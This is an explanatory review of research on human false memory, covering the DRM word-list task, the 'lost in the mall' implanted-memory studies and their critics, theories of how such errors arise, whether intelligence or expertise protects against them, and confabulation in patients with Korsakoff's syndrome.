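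These percentages don't measure how often memory fails in ordinary life, because the experimenters chose lists that tend to produce false memories. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists built to produce the error and found that they differed greatly in how often they did so. Deese's list for "butterfly" produced no false recall. The task also concerns single words, and participants have little reason to care whether "sleep" was on a list.

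On the other hand, the conditions were good for accurate memory, because the participants were university students who knew that a test was coming and took it within minutes. The error can occur even after a few seconds. In *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults*, Abadie and Rousselle (2023) gave young adults lists of eight related words and tested them after a short task with digits. The adults wrongly recognised 47% of the related words that had not been on the list. So this kind of false memory does not require a poor memory or a long delay.

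### Childhood events that never happened

Loftus and Pickrell (1995) tried to give people a memory of a whole event that never happened, at a time when psychologists were arguing over whether therapists could create memories of abuse. They gave 24 people short accounts of four childhood events. Older relatives had supplied three, and the experimenters had invented the fourth, in which the person got lost in a shopping mall. After completing a written booklet and two interviews, six people (25%) reported some memory of the invented event.

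In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 123 people in Ireland. They excluded another 63 because a relative said the person might really have got lost in a shopping centre. For everyone else, they made up a plausible story using details from the relative. In one story, a five-year-old ran ahead to the sweets aisle of a named shop, lost her mother and cried until an elderly lady helped. Over the following weeks, interviewers asked participants for more details, with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you".

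Researchers who had not done the interviews judged whether each person had a memory of the event. They found a full or partial false memory in 15% of people at the booklet stage, 19% at the first interview and 35% (43 people) at the second. One participant said she had remembered nothing the time before, but now described running down the stairs into a shop and meeting a grey-haired woman in a navy skirt. Only 10 of the 43 had what the researchers called a full memory. The other 33 had partial memories, which could consist of a few peripheral details. Pairs of researchers often disagreed about the category, so a third decided.

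At the end of the second interview, Murphy and colleagues also asked the participants directly whether they remembered the event. This gave a much lower figure, and critics have since argued for one lower still:

| Measure | Share of the 123 participants |
|---|---|
| Participants say they remember the event or believe it happened | 66% |
| Researchers find a full or partial memory | 35% |
| Participants say they remember the event | 14% |
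| Researchers find a full memory | 8% |
| Critics' estimate | 4% |

Andrews and Brewin criticized the replication in *Lost in the Mall?*. They went back to the transcripts of people judged to have false memories and looked for six core details of the story. On average, people recalled fewer than two. A fifth of those with "full" memories and 58% of those with "partial" ones did not recall being lost at all. If these percentages apply to all 43 people, about 22, or 18% of the whole sample, remembered being lost. Andrews and Brewin also thought that half the reports could be real memories, for example of another time the person got lost. *Still Lost in the Mall*, a reply defending the replication, rejects Andrews and Brewin's figure of 4% and starts from the premise that memory is reconstructive.

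Someone who does not recall being lost can hardly have a full memory of getting lost. But people also forget most details of real childhood outings, so a low count of details doesn't by itself show that a memory is absent. It is also hard to rule out that some participants remembered a real incident, because relatives don't know everything. Murphy and colleagues found three people who reported the memory from the booklet stage onwards and still claimed it after learning the purpose of the study. Excluding them would lower the 35% only to 33%, but someone with a vaguer memory of a real incident might have been less consistent.

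A false memory has to feel genuine, so the most relevant measure is how many participants said they remembered the event, which was 14%. Another 52% believed it had happened but didn't remember it. Most of them probably trusted their relative, which is reasonable and isn't a memory error. The people who said they remembered the event were less willing to testify to it in court (5.3 on a ten-point scale) than to the true events (7.2). When the interviewers revealed that one of the four stories was false, 85% of all participants correctly identified it. The experiment shows that suggestion can give some healthy adults a memory of an event that probably never happened, but these memories are usually weaker than real ones.

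### How the mistake gets past the person making it

The best-known explanation of suggested memories is the source monitoring framework. According to this framework, people often have to infer where a mental image came from, using clues such as how vivid it is, how easily it comes to mind and how well it fits with what they know. Someone who reads about a yield sign may picture one clearly and later mistake that image for something they saw. Someone who has imagined a shopping centre over several weeks may make the same mistake. Pérez-Mata and Diges note that bizarre events are hard to implant, as the framework predicts, because a person with no relevant knowledge can't build a convincing scene.

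Source monitoring alone doesn't explain where "sleep" comes from in the DRM task. Activation-monitoring theory explains it by spreading activation. Hearing "bed" makes related ideas, including "sleep", slightly more active in the mind, and fifteen such words make "sleep" very active. The person then fails to work out whether they heard the word or only thought of it. Deese's results support the spreading-activation part of the theory. He asked other people what each list word brought to mind. The more often a list's words brought the missing word to mind, the more often people who heard the list falsely recalled that word (a correlation of 0.87).

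According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store two separate records of the same experience. A verbatim trace holds the surface details, such as the exact words and the voice, and a gist trace holds the meaning, such as "words about sleep". Retrieving a verbatim trace helps people recognise words they heard and reject words they didn't, but a gist trace can lead them to accept both. Verbatim traces fade faster, so people come to rely on the gist. The gist usually makes an unheard word that fits it feel vaguely familiar. When many list words share a meaning and the test word sums it up perfectly, the gist can also produce "phantom recollection", an illusory experience of having heard the word.

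The theories are hard to separate because they predict most of the same results. They might differ on the "butterfly" list. The list seems to have a clear enough theme, but its words rarely make people think of "butterfly", and nobody falsely recalled that word. This favours spreading activation, although a defender of fuzzy-trace theory could answer that the theme is weaker than it looks.

Preventing people from silently repeating the words should damage the verbatim trace but leave the gist intact. In earlier experiments that Abadie and Rousselle describe, preventing repetition cut the estimated rate of verbatim retrieval from 39% to zero and raised false recognition from 11.5% to 31%. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this, but activation-monitoring theory can also explain it, because people who lose the details have less to check a word against. In Abadie and Rousselle's own experiment, a task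 that prevented repetition had no reliable effect on false recognition.

Implanted events are the hardest for fuzzy-trace theory to explain. As Pérez-Mata and Diges argue, a person who never got lost has no gist of getting lost. A proponent could reply that the false memory comes from the gist of the interviewer's story, but would then need to explain why the person mistakes the story for experience, which is a question about source monitoring.

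### A 2026 attempt at a unified theory

*Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, by Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim (2026), tries to bring together three kinds of recognition test that psychologists have mostly studied separately. In each, people have to reject a "lure", an item that resembles something they studied. The first is the DRM task. In the second, people who studied the word "frog" might see "frogs" and have to decide whether it is the same word. The third uses slightly altered pictures.

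Parks and colleagues propose that three processes determine whether a person accepts a lure as old:

P(accept lure) = R_f + (1 − R_f − R_r) × Φ(d′/2 − c)

- R_f is the probability of false recollection, in which the person seems to recall details of studying the lure.
- R_r is the probability of recollection rejection, in which the person recalls something that rules the lure out, such as having seen "frog" in the singular.
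- d′ measures false familiarity, or how much more familiar lures feel on average than completely new items.
- c is how cautious the person is about accepting something familiar.
- Φ converts the familiarity and caution into a probability, using the bell curve.

For example, suppose false recollection occurs for 30% of lures and recollection rejection for 10%, with d′ at 1 and c at 0.5. Familiarity then decides the remaining 60% of cases, and the person accepts half of them, so they accept 60% of lures in total (30% + 30%). The same person would accept only about 16% of completely new items. If recollection rejection rose to 40%, acceptance of lures would fall to 45%, even though false recollection stayed at 30%.

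Researchers need to ask people how confident they are to estimate the three processes separately. The model assumes that false recollection makes people sure an item is old, recollection rejection makes them sure it is new, and familiarity produces answers at every level of confidence. Parks and colleagues found 20 suitable sets of results in 11 published studies, and the model fitted all of them closely.

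A good fit is modest evidence, since three adjustable quantities can fit many simple curves. Stronger evidence is that the three estimates changed independently. Telling people to pay attention to singular and plural forms mainly increased recollection rejection. In the DRM task, stronger links between the lures and the studied words increased false recollection and false familiarity but left rejection unchanged. The relative sizes of the three estimates also varied between experiments. In one brain-scanning study with DRM lists, the estimate of false recollection was close to zero, so the error can occur without the vivid "remembering" in Roediger and McDermott's experiment.

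Researchers have so far fitted the model only to group averages from old studies. It also describes the decision at the time of the test, not how "sleep" came to mind, so it doesn't settle the dispute between the spreading activation and gist explanations. Parks and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the model applies to misinformation.

### People who make one error need not make the other

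If a single weakness in checking sources caused both effects, people who falsely recalled "sleep" should also be more easily misled about a robbery. Ost and colleagues tested this by giving their 120 students both five DRM lists and the false information about the footage. Both effects appeared clearly, and the students accepted 68% of the missing words on the recognition test. But the two effects were unrelated. The average of 30 correlations between different measures of them was −0.01, and the strongest was −0.10, the opposite direction from the one expected.

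Neither test was very reliable, which could have hidden a real relationship. Ost and colleagues calculated that this would shrink any true correlation to between 50% and 60% of its size, and argued that they would still have detected it. That is right for a strong correlation, but a true correlation of 0.2 would have appeared as only about 0.11, which is too small to detect dependably with 120 people. The study therefore rules out a strong general tendency to remember falsely, but not a weak one.

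In some studies, but not consistently, people who report memories of past lives or alien abduction have made more DRM errors. Ost and colleagues suggest that errors people generate themselves may share a cause that errors suggested by others do not have. Findings about who resists one kind of false memory, including whether more intelligent people do, may not hold for another kind.

### False memory as the price of a useful memory

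Some psychologists and philosophers argue that false memories are by-products of processes people would be worse off without. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* (Puddifoot and Bortolotti, 2018) develops this argument with the example of Antonia, whose partner gives her a shopping list of butter, eggs, baking powder and flour. She leaves the list at work and later falsely remembers that sugar was on it. But the same process lets her remember that she needs ingredients for a cake, so she can work out most of what to buy and what her partner is planning.

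Associating things that usually occur together is useful in a similar way. In an experiment that Puddifoot and Bortolotti cite, people spent ten minutes in an office and then recalled typical office items that weren't there. But someone who associates such items with offices will often be right about what to expect in the next one. Imagination may lead to similar memory errors, since people seem to use some of the same mental systems to remember the past and imagine the future.

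The argument applies only to the process, because Antonia gains nothing from her false belief about the sugar. It also doesn't show that her mistake was unavoidable, since a person can remember the theme of a list and still reject a word that wasn't on it. One student in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment noticed that the lists seemed designed to make her think of a missing word, and she never falsely recalled one. But awareness doesn't reliably prevent the error. In informal demonstrations, graduate students who knew that the experimenters wanted to induce false memories still showed the effect strongly.

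Some evidence also suggests that the error increases as people get better at extracting meaning. Abadie and Rousselle gave their lists to children aged eight to ten as well as to young adults. The children falsely recognised 42% of related words and the adults 47%. Phantom recollection accounted for 16% of the children's false memories and half of the adults'. This is consistent with the by-product argument, since fuzzy-trace theory holds that memory for gist improves during childhood. But adults and children differ in many other ways, and the comparison does not measure whether the people who made more errors also generalised better.

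## Comparing people: do the more able misremember less?

More intelligent people are slightly better at resisting false details that others suggest to them. But knowing more about a subject can make some memory errors more common, and an extraordinary memory does not prevent them.

### Intelligence and misleading details

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Individual differences in false memory from misinformation*, gave 436 students at Beijing Normal University a misinformation test and a long series of ability tests. The students watched two stories told in slides, one about a man breaking into a car and one about a man stealing a girl's wallet. Half an hour later they read a sentence about each slide, supposedly from an eyewitness. For each story, 12 of the 50 sentences were wrong. If the slide showed the thief hiding behind a door, for example, the sentence might put him behind a tree.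 Ten minutes later, the students answered multiple-choice questions about what they saw in the slides. The options were the true detail, the false one from the sentence and a new one, such as "behind the car".

On average, students chose the true detail 60% of the time, the suggested detail 32% and the new detail 8%. Some students never chose a suggested detail, and one chose 88% of them. Students who chose more of the suggested details about one story also tended to choose more about the other (a correlation of 0.58), so the test measured a real difference between people, at least on the day they took it.

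Zhu and colleagues measured intelligence with Raven's matrices, in which people find the missing piece of an abstract pattern, and parts of the Wechsler scale, a standard IQ test. The Wechsler's verbal half includes general knowledge, and its performance half includes tasks such as copying designs with blocks. The researchers also asked the students where they remembered each answer from. The "strict" columns below count a suggested detail only if the student claimed to have seen it in the slides and reported no conflict with the sentence. This happened for 12% of the misleading details.

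| Test | Correlation with choosing suggested details | Variance explained | Correlation, strict measure | Variance explained, strict measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | −0.35 | 12% | −0.23 | 5% |
| Wechsler, performance | −0.29 | 8% | −0.18 | 3% |
| Wechsler, verbal | −0.13 | 2% | −0.10 | 1% |
| Recall of pictures | −0.18 | 3% | −0.05 | 0% |
| Working memory | −0.17 | 3% | −0.13 | 2% |

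The variance explained, which is the square of the correlation, is the share of the differences between students that a test score can predict. A student one standard deviation above the average on Raven's matrices would choose about 26% of the suggested details, compared with about 38% for a student one standard deviation below. On the strict measure, the figures would be about 10% and 14%.

The strict measure is closer to a false memory, which has to feel genuine. For more than 60% of the suggested details they chose, students said they had read the detail, noticed a conflict or guessed, so those choices did not meet the strict measure. The more intelligent students may therefore have done better partly by following the instruction to answer from the slides. The lower correlations on the strict measure fit this explanation, but rarer errors are also harder to measure reliably, which alone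 weakens correlations.

Raven's matrices predicted errors better than any of the memory tests. Raven's scores and three tests of perception together explained 15% of the variation between people on the looser measure, and adding the memory scores did not improve the prediction. Zhu and colleagues conclude that poor memory does not fully explain false memory. But their two picture-memory tests had a correlation of only 0.02, so the tests may have measured memory badly.

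The students were also unusually able, with an average IQ over 120, and their scores had a standard deviation of less than 10, compared with 15 in the general population. Zhu and colleagues argue that this narrow range makes the relationship look weaker than it is. If the same linear relationship held for everyone, the correlation with performance IQ would strengthen from −0.29 to about −0.42, and the variance explained would rise from 8% to 18%. But the relationship may not be linear. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson has argued that it is easier to find when a study includes people of below-average intelligence, so differences in ability might matter less among more able people.

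These are also only correlations. A student who tries hard in the laboratory will probably do better on Raven's matrices and watch the slides more carefully, so higher scorers could misremember less even if intelligence does nothing to protect memory.

### Other studies of misinformation

In *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene (2024) searched for every published study that compared adults' cognitive abilities with their susceptibility to misinformation. They found nine usable studies, which reported 23 associations. In 21 of these, people with greater ability were significantly less susceptible. Both exceptions involved verbal ability.

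This is less conclusive than it looks. Eleven of the 23 associations came from the same students, tested by Zhu and colleagues. The number of significant results is also a poor guide to the size of an effect, since with 436 people even a correlation of 0.10 is statistically significant. Brassil and colleagues did not calculate an average because the nine studies measured misinformation effects in such different ways.

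Brassil and colleagues also excluded Powers, Andriks and Loftus (1979), which found no significant correlation between susceptibility and scores on a college entrance test. The scores came from admission records, and testing conditions may have varied. Excluding the study was reasonable, but if all three of its relevant results were null, including them would have changed the count from 21 out of 23 to 21 out of 26. Brassil and colleagues dropped two more papers that did not report the necessary statistics, and researchers may be more likely to omit statistics when they find no effect. Only one of the nine included studies had a publicly registered analysis plan, and six used only students. The direction of the effect is believable, but nobody has a good estimate of its size in the general population.

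Zhu and colleagues list two other null results. Tata (1983) found no association between a reading test and interrogative suggestibility, the tendency to give in to leading questions. Salthouse and Siedlecki (2007) found no significant relationship between Wechsler scores and false recognition of words, faces or patterns of dots. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Tata and Powers found nothing because they used tests of achievement, not intelligence. The weak results for verbal IQ in their own study fit this explanation, but it cannot account for Salthouse and Siedlecki's result, because they used an intelligence test. A better explanation for that result is that they studied a different kind of error, which did not depend on suggestion. Ost and colleagues found that people who make one kind of memory error do not necessarily make another.

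### How ability might protect people

More able people may be better at checking where a memory came from, which is called source monitoring. Ball, Robison and colleagues (2021) tested this with 446 students in *Individual Differences in Disqualifying Monitoring Underlie False Recognition*. They measured working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while doing something else, by having students memorise letters while solving sums or judging sentences. They measured source monitoring by asking whether a man or a woman had spoken a word, or in which quarter of the screen a picture had appeared.

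The students also took two kinds of false-memory test: the DRM task and a test using compound words, in which someone who studied "nosebleed" and "skydive" might wrongly recognise "nosedive". Using several tests of each ability let Ball and colleagues reduce the influence of errors specific to any one test.

Students with better working memory were better at telling the studied words from these lures. But source monitoring fully mediated this relationship, so working memory made no reliable difference among students with equally good source monitoring. Unsworth and Brewer had found the same in 2010. Students with better source monitoring also said more often that they had rejected a lure by recalling something that ruled it out, such as having studied "skydive", not "nosedive". Warning some students about the lures beforehand did not change the pattern.

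The result suggests a plausible way that ability could reduce misremembering, but does not prove it. Everyone took the tests over about two hours, and the statistics cannot show whether working memory improves source monitoring or whether both depend on something else, such as attention. The source tests and the false-memory tests are also similar, because in both, people have to recognise things they have just studied. Working memory is also not the same as intelligence, and its correlation with Raven's matrices in the Beijing sample was only 0.27.

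Gatti, Rinaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic and episodic processes differently predict false memories in the DRM task*, did not find the same role for source memory. Students who were better at recognising words from an unrelated list made fewer false recognitions in the DRM task, but those who were better at remembering whether a word had been red or blue did not. The words in a DRM list normally all come from the same source, so being good at remembering a word's source may not help much. With only 64 students, all Italian, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

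People can also avoid errors by holding back the first answer that comes to mind. Gronchi, Righi and colleagues (2023), in *Intuitive thinking predicts false memory formation*, gave 69 students three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who avoided the tempting answers, whether or not they found the right ones, also tended to falsely recall fewer missing words in the DRM task (a correlation of −0.31). The correlation with the number of correct answers was weaker (−0.21) and not statistically reliable. Working memory, measured by having students repeat digits, was almost unrelated to false recall.

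In a second study, Gronchi and colleagues tried to change how people thought. They asked 136 students to write at least eight sentences about a time when either careful reasoning or intuition had served them well. The students then did the DRM task:

| Writing exercise | Real words recalled | Missing words falsely recalled | Missing words falsely recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoning | 53% | 21% | 62% |
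| Intuition | 54% | 31% | 63% |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiment assigned writing topics at random. It suggests that willingness to check an answer matters as well as ability. But everyone did the writing exercise, so the results don't show whether thinking about reasoning reduced errors or thinking about intuition increased them. Ten points is a surprisingly large difference for a few sentences of writing to make, and other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

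### Extraordinary memories

A good memory for detail does not fully protect people from false memories. The rare people with highly superior autobiographical memory can recall their own past in remarkable detail, often including what they did on a particular date many years ago. Patihis and colleagues (2013) gave some of them several false-memory tests and found them susceptible to misinformation and other memory distortions. In the DRM task, they made errors at about the same rate as people with ordinary memory.

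Brassil and colleagues advise caution about this finding. The ability seems to be limited to events in a person's own life, so it may not help with a list of words or a stranger's theft. A brain-scanning study also found structural differences in regions involved in autobiographical memory, so these people may not simply be at the top of the normal range. Their errors show that an exceptional memory of one kind doesn't guarantee accurate recall of everything else. A better memory for the details of a list could still help, as Ball and colleagues' study of students suggests.

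### Why older children can make more errors than younger ones

Adults do better than children on almost any test of ability, yet they often make more errors in the DRM task. *Developmental reversals in false memory* (Brainerd, Reyna and Ceci, 2008) reviewed the evidence for this reversal. Fuzzy-trace theory predicted that errors based on meaning would increase as children became better at connecting related things, although most studies had found that susceptibility to memory distortion declined between early childhood and young adulthood.

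An experiment in *Explaining Developmental Reversals in False Memory* tested this prediction more directly than comparing ages alone. Children aged 6, 10 and 14 studied lists that included members of familiar categories. Older children made more false-memory errors than younger ones when the words on a list had related meanings, but fewer when the children could not form such connections between the words. The unlisted words used to test for false memories were the same in both cases.

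This is strong evidence that connecting words by meaning contributes to the errors. Older children's errors should have increased with both kinds of list if they were just more willing to accept unfamiliar words, and decreased with both if they simply had better memories. Another experiment ruled out the possibility that young children have general difficulty relating the items on a list.

In *What is false memory development the development of?*, the psychologist Mark Howe (2008) agrees that age affects these errors but disputes the theory's explanation, citing studies that challenge one of its main assumptions. Older children know more words and more associations between them, so spreading activation could also explain the experiment's results.

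Errors from suggestion usually follow the opposite course, declining gradually from childhood to adulthood. Otgaar, Howe and colleagues describe this as the established pattern, although they study an exception to it. Knowing less can sometimes protect children even from suggestion, because they have fewer expectations about an event and so are less likely to fill in a detail that fits them. Susceptibility increases again in old age. Brassil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, in which people over 65 were moderately more prone to the misinformation effect than younger adults. The best-supported explanation is a decline in cognitive functioning, including source monitoring.

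Age therefore isn't a simple test of whether intelligence helps. Between the ages of 6 and 20, people's knowledge, language and memory for detail all improve, and these changes can have opposite effects on the same error.

### What experts remember that was not there

Comparing experts with novices of the same age removes many of these differences. In *The Dark Side of Expertise*, Castel and colleagues (2007) had people with high and low knowledge of American football study a list of animal names that were also team names. The experts recalled more of the names, but they also falsely recalled more animal names that were not on the list. To check whether the experts' memories differed in general, the researchers also used a list of body parts, and on that list the two groups did not differ in correct or false recall.

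Given the results on the control list, generally poor memory is an unlikely explanation. Castel and colleagues argue that experts organise a list around what they already know, which helps them recall the names they studied but also brings to mind other names from the same group. According to Pansky, Oren and colleagues (2018), Baird found a similar pattern in 2003 among investment experts, who recalled more investment-related words than novices did but also added more that they had not studied.

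A novice has less opportunity to make this mistake, because someone who doesn't know that the Dolphins are a football team has no football-related reason to add "dolphin" to the list. So the extra errors don't mean that an expert's memory is worse overall. Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025) point out in *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise* that expertise usually improves recognition, as it does for chess masters remembering chess positions and radiologists remembering mammograms.

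Strong interest in a subject also seems to bring both more accurate memories and more false ones. *Knowing too much*, a news release from University College Dublin, describes an experiment in which Ciara Greene and Anthony O'Connell asked people about news events on the topics that interested them most and least. For each topic, three events were real and one was fictional. People had more accurate memories of the topic that interested them most, but 25% also had a false memory about it, compared with 10% for the less interesting topic. Some people may have assumed that they must have heard of any important event in their favourite subject.

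*Knowing too much* reports four studies of shopping decisions in which experts inadvertently filled gaps in their memory of products with details that made the products easier to compare. For example, a camera expert who reads about the battery life of one camera and the weight of another might later recall a battery life for both. A novice may not know which features are worth comparing.

Knowledge can also help people notice an error. Researchers asked biology and history graduate students questions with false premises, such as which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil in (they were looking for gold). The students missed fewer errors in their own subject and were less likely to repeat them later. They still missed some, even when the errors were in bold and underlined.

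### Detail, meaning and a test from 2026

These findings fit together if ability does two things. Remembering and checking details helps a person reject false memories. Knowing what usually goes together helps a person recall real items, but it also suggests items that were not there. A witness misled about a door mainly needs to remember the detail, while a football expert recalling a list of teams also has to reject names that fit the list but were not on it. Likewise, the engineer in the earlier example knew more about traffic, and so had a stronger reason to recall a speeding car as slower than it was.

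Under the three-process model from the previous section, more able people could accept either more or fewer lures. The person in that section's example accepted 60% of lures, with false recollection at 30% and recollection rejection at 10%. If greater knowledge raises false recollection to 40% and nothing else changes, the person will accept 65% of lures. If better recall of details also raises recollection rejection to 30%, acceptance will fall to 55%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

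Gatti and colleagues found support for both effects in the same people. To measure how strongly related words were connected in each student's memory, they flashed one word on a screen and timed how quickly the student recognised the next string of letters as a real word. The more a related first word sped up a student's responses, the more missing words that student falsely recognised in the DRM task. Students who better remembered which words they had studied falsely recognised fewer. But the sample was small (64 people), and the evidence for the effect of meaning was only moderately strong (p = 0.03).

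In the preprint *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested the broader claim that false memories are a by-product of a useful ability to generalise. If so, people who are good at generalising should have more of them. The researchers gave 202 young adults four measures of specificity, or memory for detail, and four of generalisation. The specificity measures included telling a hammer they had seen from a similar one and picking out an object's exact colour. The generalisation measures included sorting new faces into families and connecting things they had never seen together. For example, participants who had learned that coffee went with a blanket and the blanket with cherries had to match coffee with cherries.

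In the DRM task, participants recalled 77% of the real words and falsely recalled 43% of the related words missing from the lists. People with better memory for detail made fewer of these errors, as Warner and colleagues expected (a correlation of −0.22). People who were better at generalising also made slightly fewer errors (−0.15), although the theory predicted they would make more. The two abilities were strongly correlated (0.66). After the researchers allowed for memory for detail, generalisation had almost no relationship with false recall, but it was still associated with recalling more of the real words.

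This counts against the idea that being better at seeing patterns necessarily brings more false memories, but it doesn't rule out a small increase. The margin of error for the effect of generalisation, calculated from the published correlations, is roughly 0.18 in either direction. The specificity score predicted only about 5% of the differences between people in false recall, so most of those differences remain unexplained.

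A process can also cause errors even if the people who are best at it don't make the most errors. Warner and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people sometimes mixed up details of two events after connecting them. The confusion appeared only after the researchers had tested people on the connection. Someone who is good at connecting events may also be good at remembering their details, which could offset the errors that connecting them causes.

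The results of Warner and colleagues fit the others more easily if general skill at finding patterns is different from knowledge of particular associations. Nearly every adult knows that beds and dreams go with sleep, so differences between adults in the DRM task may depend mostly on memory for detail. Young children differ more in whether they make such connections, and adults differ greatly in how much they know about football. In both cases, the people with more knowledge made more errors that fit what they knew. This explanation is a guess, because none of these studies measured relevant knowledge, general pattern-finding and memory for detail in the same people. A study that did so with both football lists and ordinary word lists could test it.

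### Feeling knowledgeable and judging evidence

Some people claim knowledge that they cannot possibly have. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people to rate their knowledge of personal finance and their familiarity with financial terms, some of them invented, such as "annualized credit". People who rated their own knowledge more highly claimed to know more of the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for their actual knowledge. In another experiment, some people took an easy geography quiz, which made them feel knowledgeable, and others took a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz were more likely to claim familiarity with places that did not exist.

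These experiments are evidence about confidence more than ability. A person who feels like an expert may find a term vaguely familiar and infer that she has seen it before. Real experts could make the same inference, but their knowledge could also help them notice that a term makes no sense. The results don't show that learning more about finance makes people claim knowledge they don't have.

Intelligence doesn't seem to make people more aware of such weaknesses. The bias blind spot is the tendency to notice bias more readily in others than in oneself. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, described several common biases to people and asked how prone they and others were to each. People with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. They might have been right that they were less biased than average,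 but people with smaller blind spots were no better at avoiding the biases, so knowing that one is fallible in general is evidently not enough to detect a particular mistake.

Ability might even help people defend a conclusion they already favour. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and colleagues (2017) gave Americans a table of results from an experiment and asked what it showed. The correct answer required comparing proportions. For example, if 200 of 300 people who used a skin cream improved, and 80 of 100 who didn't use it improved, the cream group did worse (67% against 80%), even though more people in it improved. People who were good with numbers solved the skin cream problem more often, but when the same kind of table was about gun control, they mainly did better when the correct answer suited their politics. The political divide was therefore widest among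 the most numerate.

The proposed explanation is that people check the arithmetic more carefully when the obvious answer is unwelcome, and numerate people are better able to find the flaw. Replications have had mixed results. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. The original finding is therefore weak evidence that intelligence makes people more biased in general. Even a reliable result would have little bearing on misremembering, because a wrong answer about a table is a mistake in reasoning, not a false memory.

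Higher ability seems to help when people learn that something they believed was false. De keersmaecker and Roets (2017), in *'Fake news': Incorrect, but hard to correct*, gave participants damaging information about a fictional woman and then told them exactly which information was false, so they did not have to find the error themselves. After the correction, people with higher cognitive ability had opinions of her close to those of people who had never read the false information. Those with lower ability adjusted their opinions less and still judged her more harshly.

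## Patients who confabulate, and healthy people who explain choices they never made

A person with a normal IQ can sincerely tell a doctor that the year is 1976 when it is after 2000. Healthy people make a milder version of this error when they explain their own choices.

### Clinical confabulation

Sergei Korsakoff, a Russian psychiatrist, first described confabulation in the late nineteenth century, in patients who had lost much of their memory. In 1901, Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished two types, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*. In "confabulation of embarrassment", the patient filled a gap in memory, often with real events from another time. The second type, spontaneous confabulation, consisted of dream-like ideas. Doctors now usually distinguish provoked confabulation, which is a response to a question, from spontaneous confabulation, which occurs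 without one.

Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a 61-year-old man who drank a bottle of whisky a day. He had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). It was August in the early 2000s, but C said that it was December 1976 and that he was 42. He thought Richard Nixon was the American president and Margaret Thatcher the British prime minister, although neither held that office in 1976. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there for two days. He added that he had visited several times "on previous projects" and had weighed chickens and checked their quality.

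Some of what C said had once been true. He said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, but he had done that job about thirty years earlier. He also said that his brother had emigrated, although the brother visited him every week.

Kopelman asked C a standard set of questions, including some that almost anyone would answer with "I don't know". C gave definite answers to unusually many of those when they concerned his own life. He also said that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. So he lacked the information but didn't notice that he lacked it, which left him no reason to say "I don't know".

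### Confabulating with a normal IQ

C's IQ was 90, within the range that covers about two thirds of people. A reading test suggested it had been about 101 before his illness. His results were mixed on tests of executive function, the ability to plan, switch between rules and control one's own thinking. He did very badly at listing words that begin with a given letter and at working out rules for sorting cards, but he scored in the lower part of the normal range on two other tests.

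Kopelman also reports scores for three patients who confabulated when they first fell ill but had stopped by the time they were tested. The average score on the memory index is 100.

| Patient | Confabulating around the time of testing? | Estimated IQ before illness | IQ when tested | Memory index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, former aircraft technician | Yes | 101 | 90 | Severely impaired on all tests |
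| F, secretary | No | 115 | 115 | Below 50 |
| G, schoolteacher | No | 110 | 118 | 65 |
| K, schoolteacher | No | 124 | 129 | 69 |

C's case alone proves that a normal IQ does not guarantee good monitoring. It doesn't prove that intelligence and monitoring are unrelated, since a more intelligent patient might have caught some of the errors that C missed. C's poor scores on executive tests don't show what had failed, because listing words and sorting cards don't require a person to check a memory.

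The other three patients show that very poor memory does not by itself make a person confabulate. Their estimated IQs from before the illness also suggest that above-average intelligence did not protect them from confabulating at its start. But that stage brings general confusion, and nobody knows how they would have scored on an intelligence test then.

Some patients also act on their confabulations. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who kept leaving therapy sessions because she believed she worked at the hospital and had patients to see. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Schnider gives no IQ scores for either woman, but both had professional training and were surrounded by evidence that they were patients.

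Patients who act this way have most often had a head injury, encephalitis or a burst aneurysm (a weak, bulging section) of the anterior communicating artery, near the front of the brain. Schnider reports that the location of the damage matters more than its cause. In every known patient with damage confined to a limited area, the damage affected the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, which lies behind and above the eyes near the midline, or regions directly connected to it. The anterior communicating artery also supplies the basal forebrain, just behind this area, so a burst aneurysm often damages it too.

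### Three explanations

Schnider proposes that the orbitofrontal cortex normally signals when a memory has nothing to do with the present. Without this signal, the psychiatrist's old habit of seeing patients feels to her like a current duty.

He tested the idea with a long series of pictures, some of which appeared more than once. Patients had to say when a picture was a repeat. They then went through the same pictures again and had to identify only repeats within the second run. Every picture was now familiar, so they had to distinguish those they had already seen in this run from those they had seen only in the first. Other patients with amnesia did about as well as before, but the confabulating patients wrongly identified many more pictures as repeats. As individual patients recovered the ability to do this task, they also stopped confabulating and regained their sense of where they were.

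In healthy people, brain recordings show a distinct response to these misleading pictures after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the brain activity that Schnider links to recognition. If he is right, conscious reasoning begins too late to prevent the error, and a patient may reason well from a memory that already feels current.

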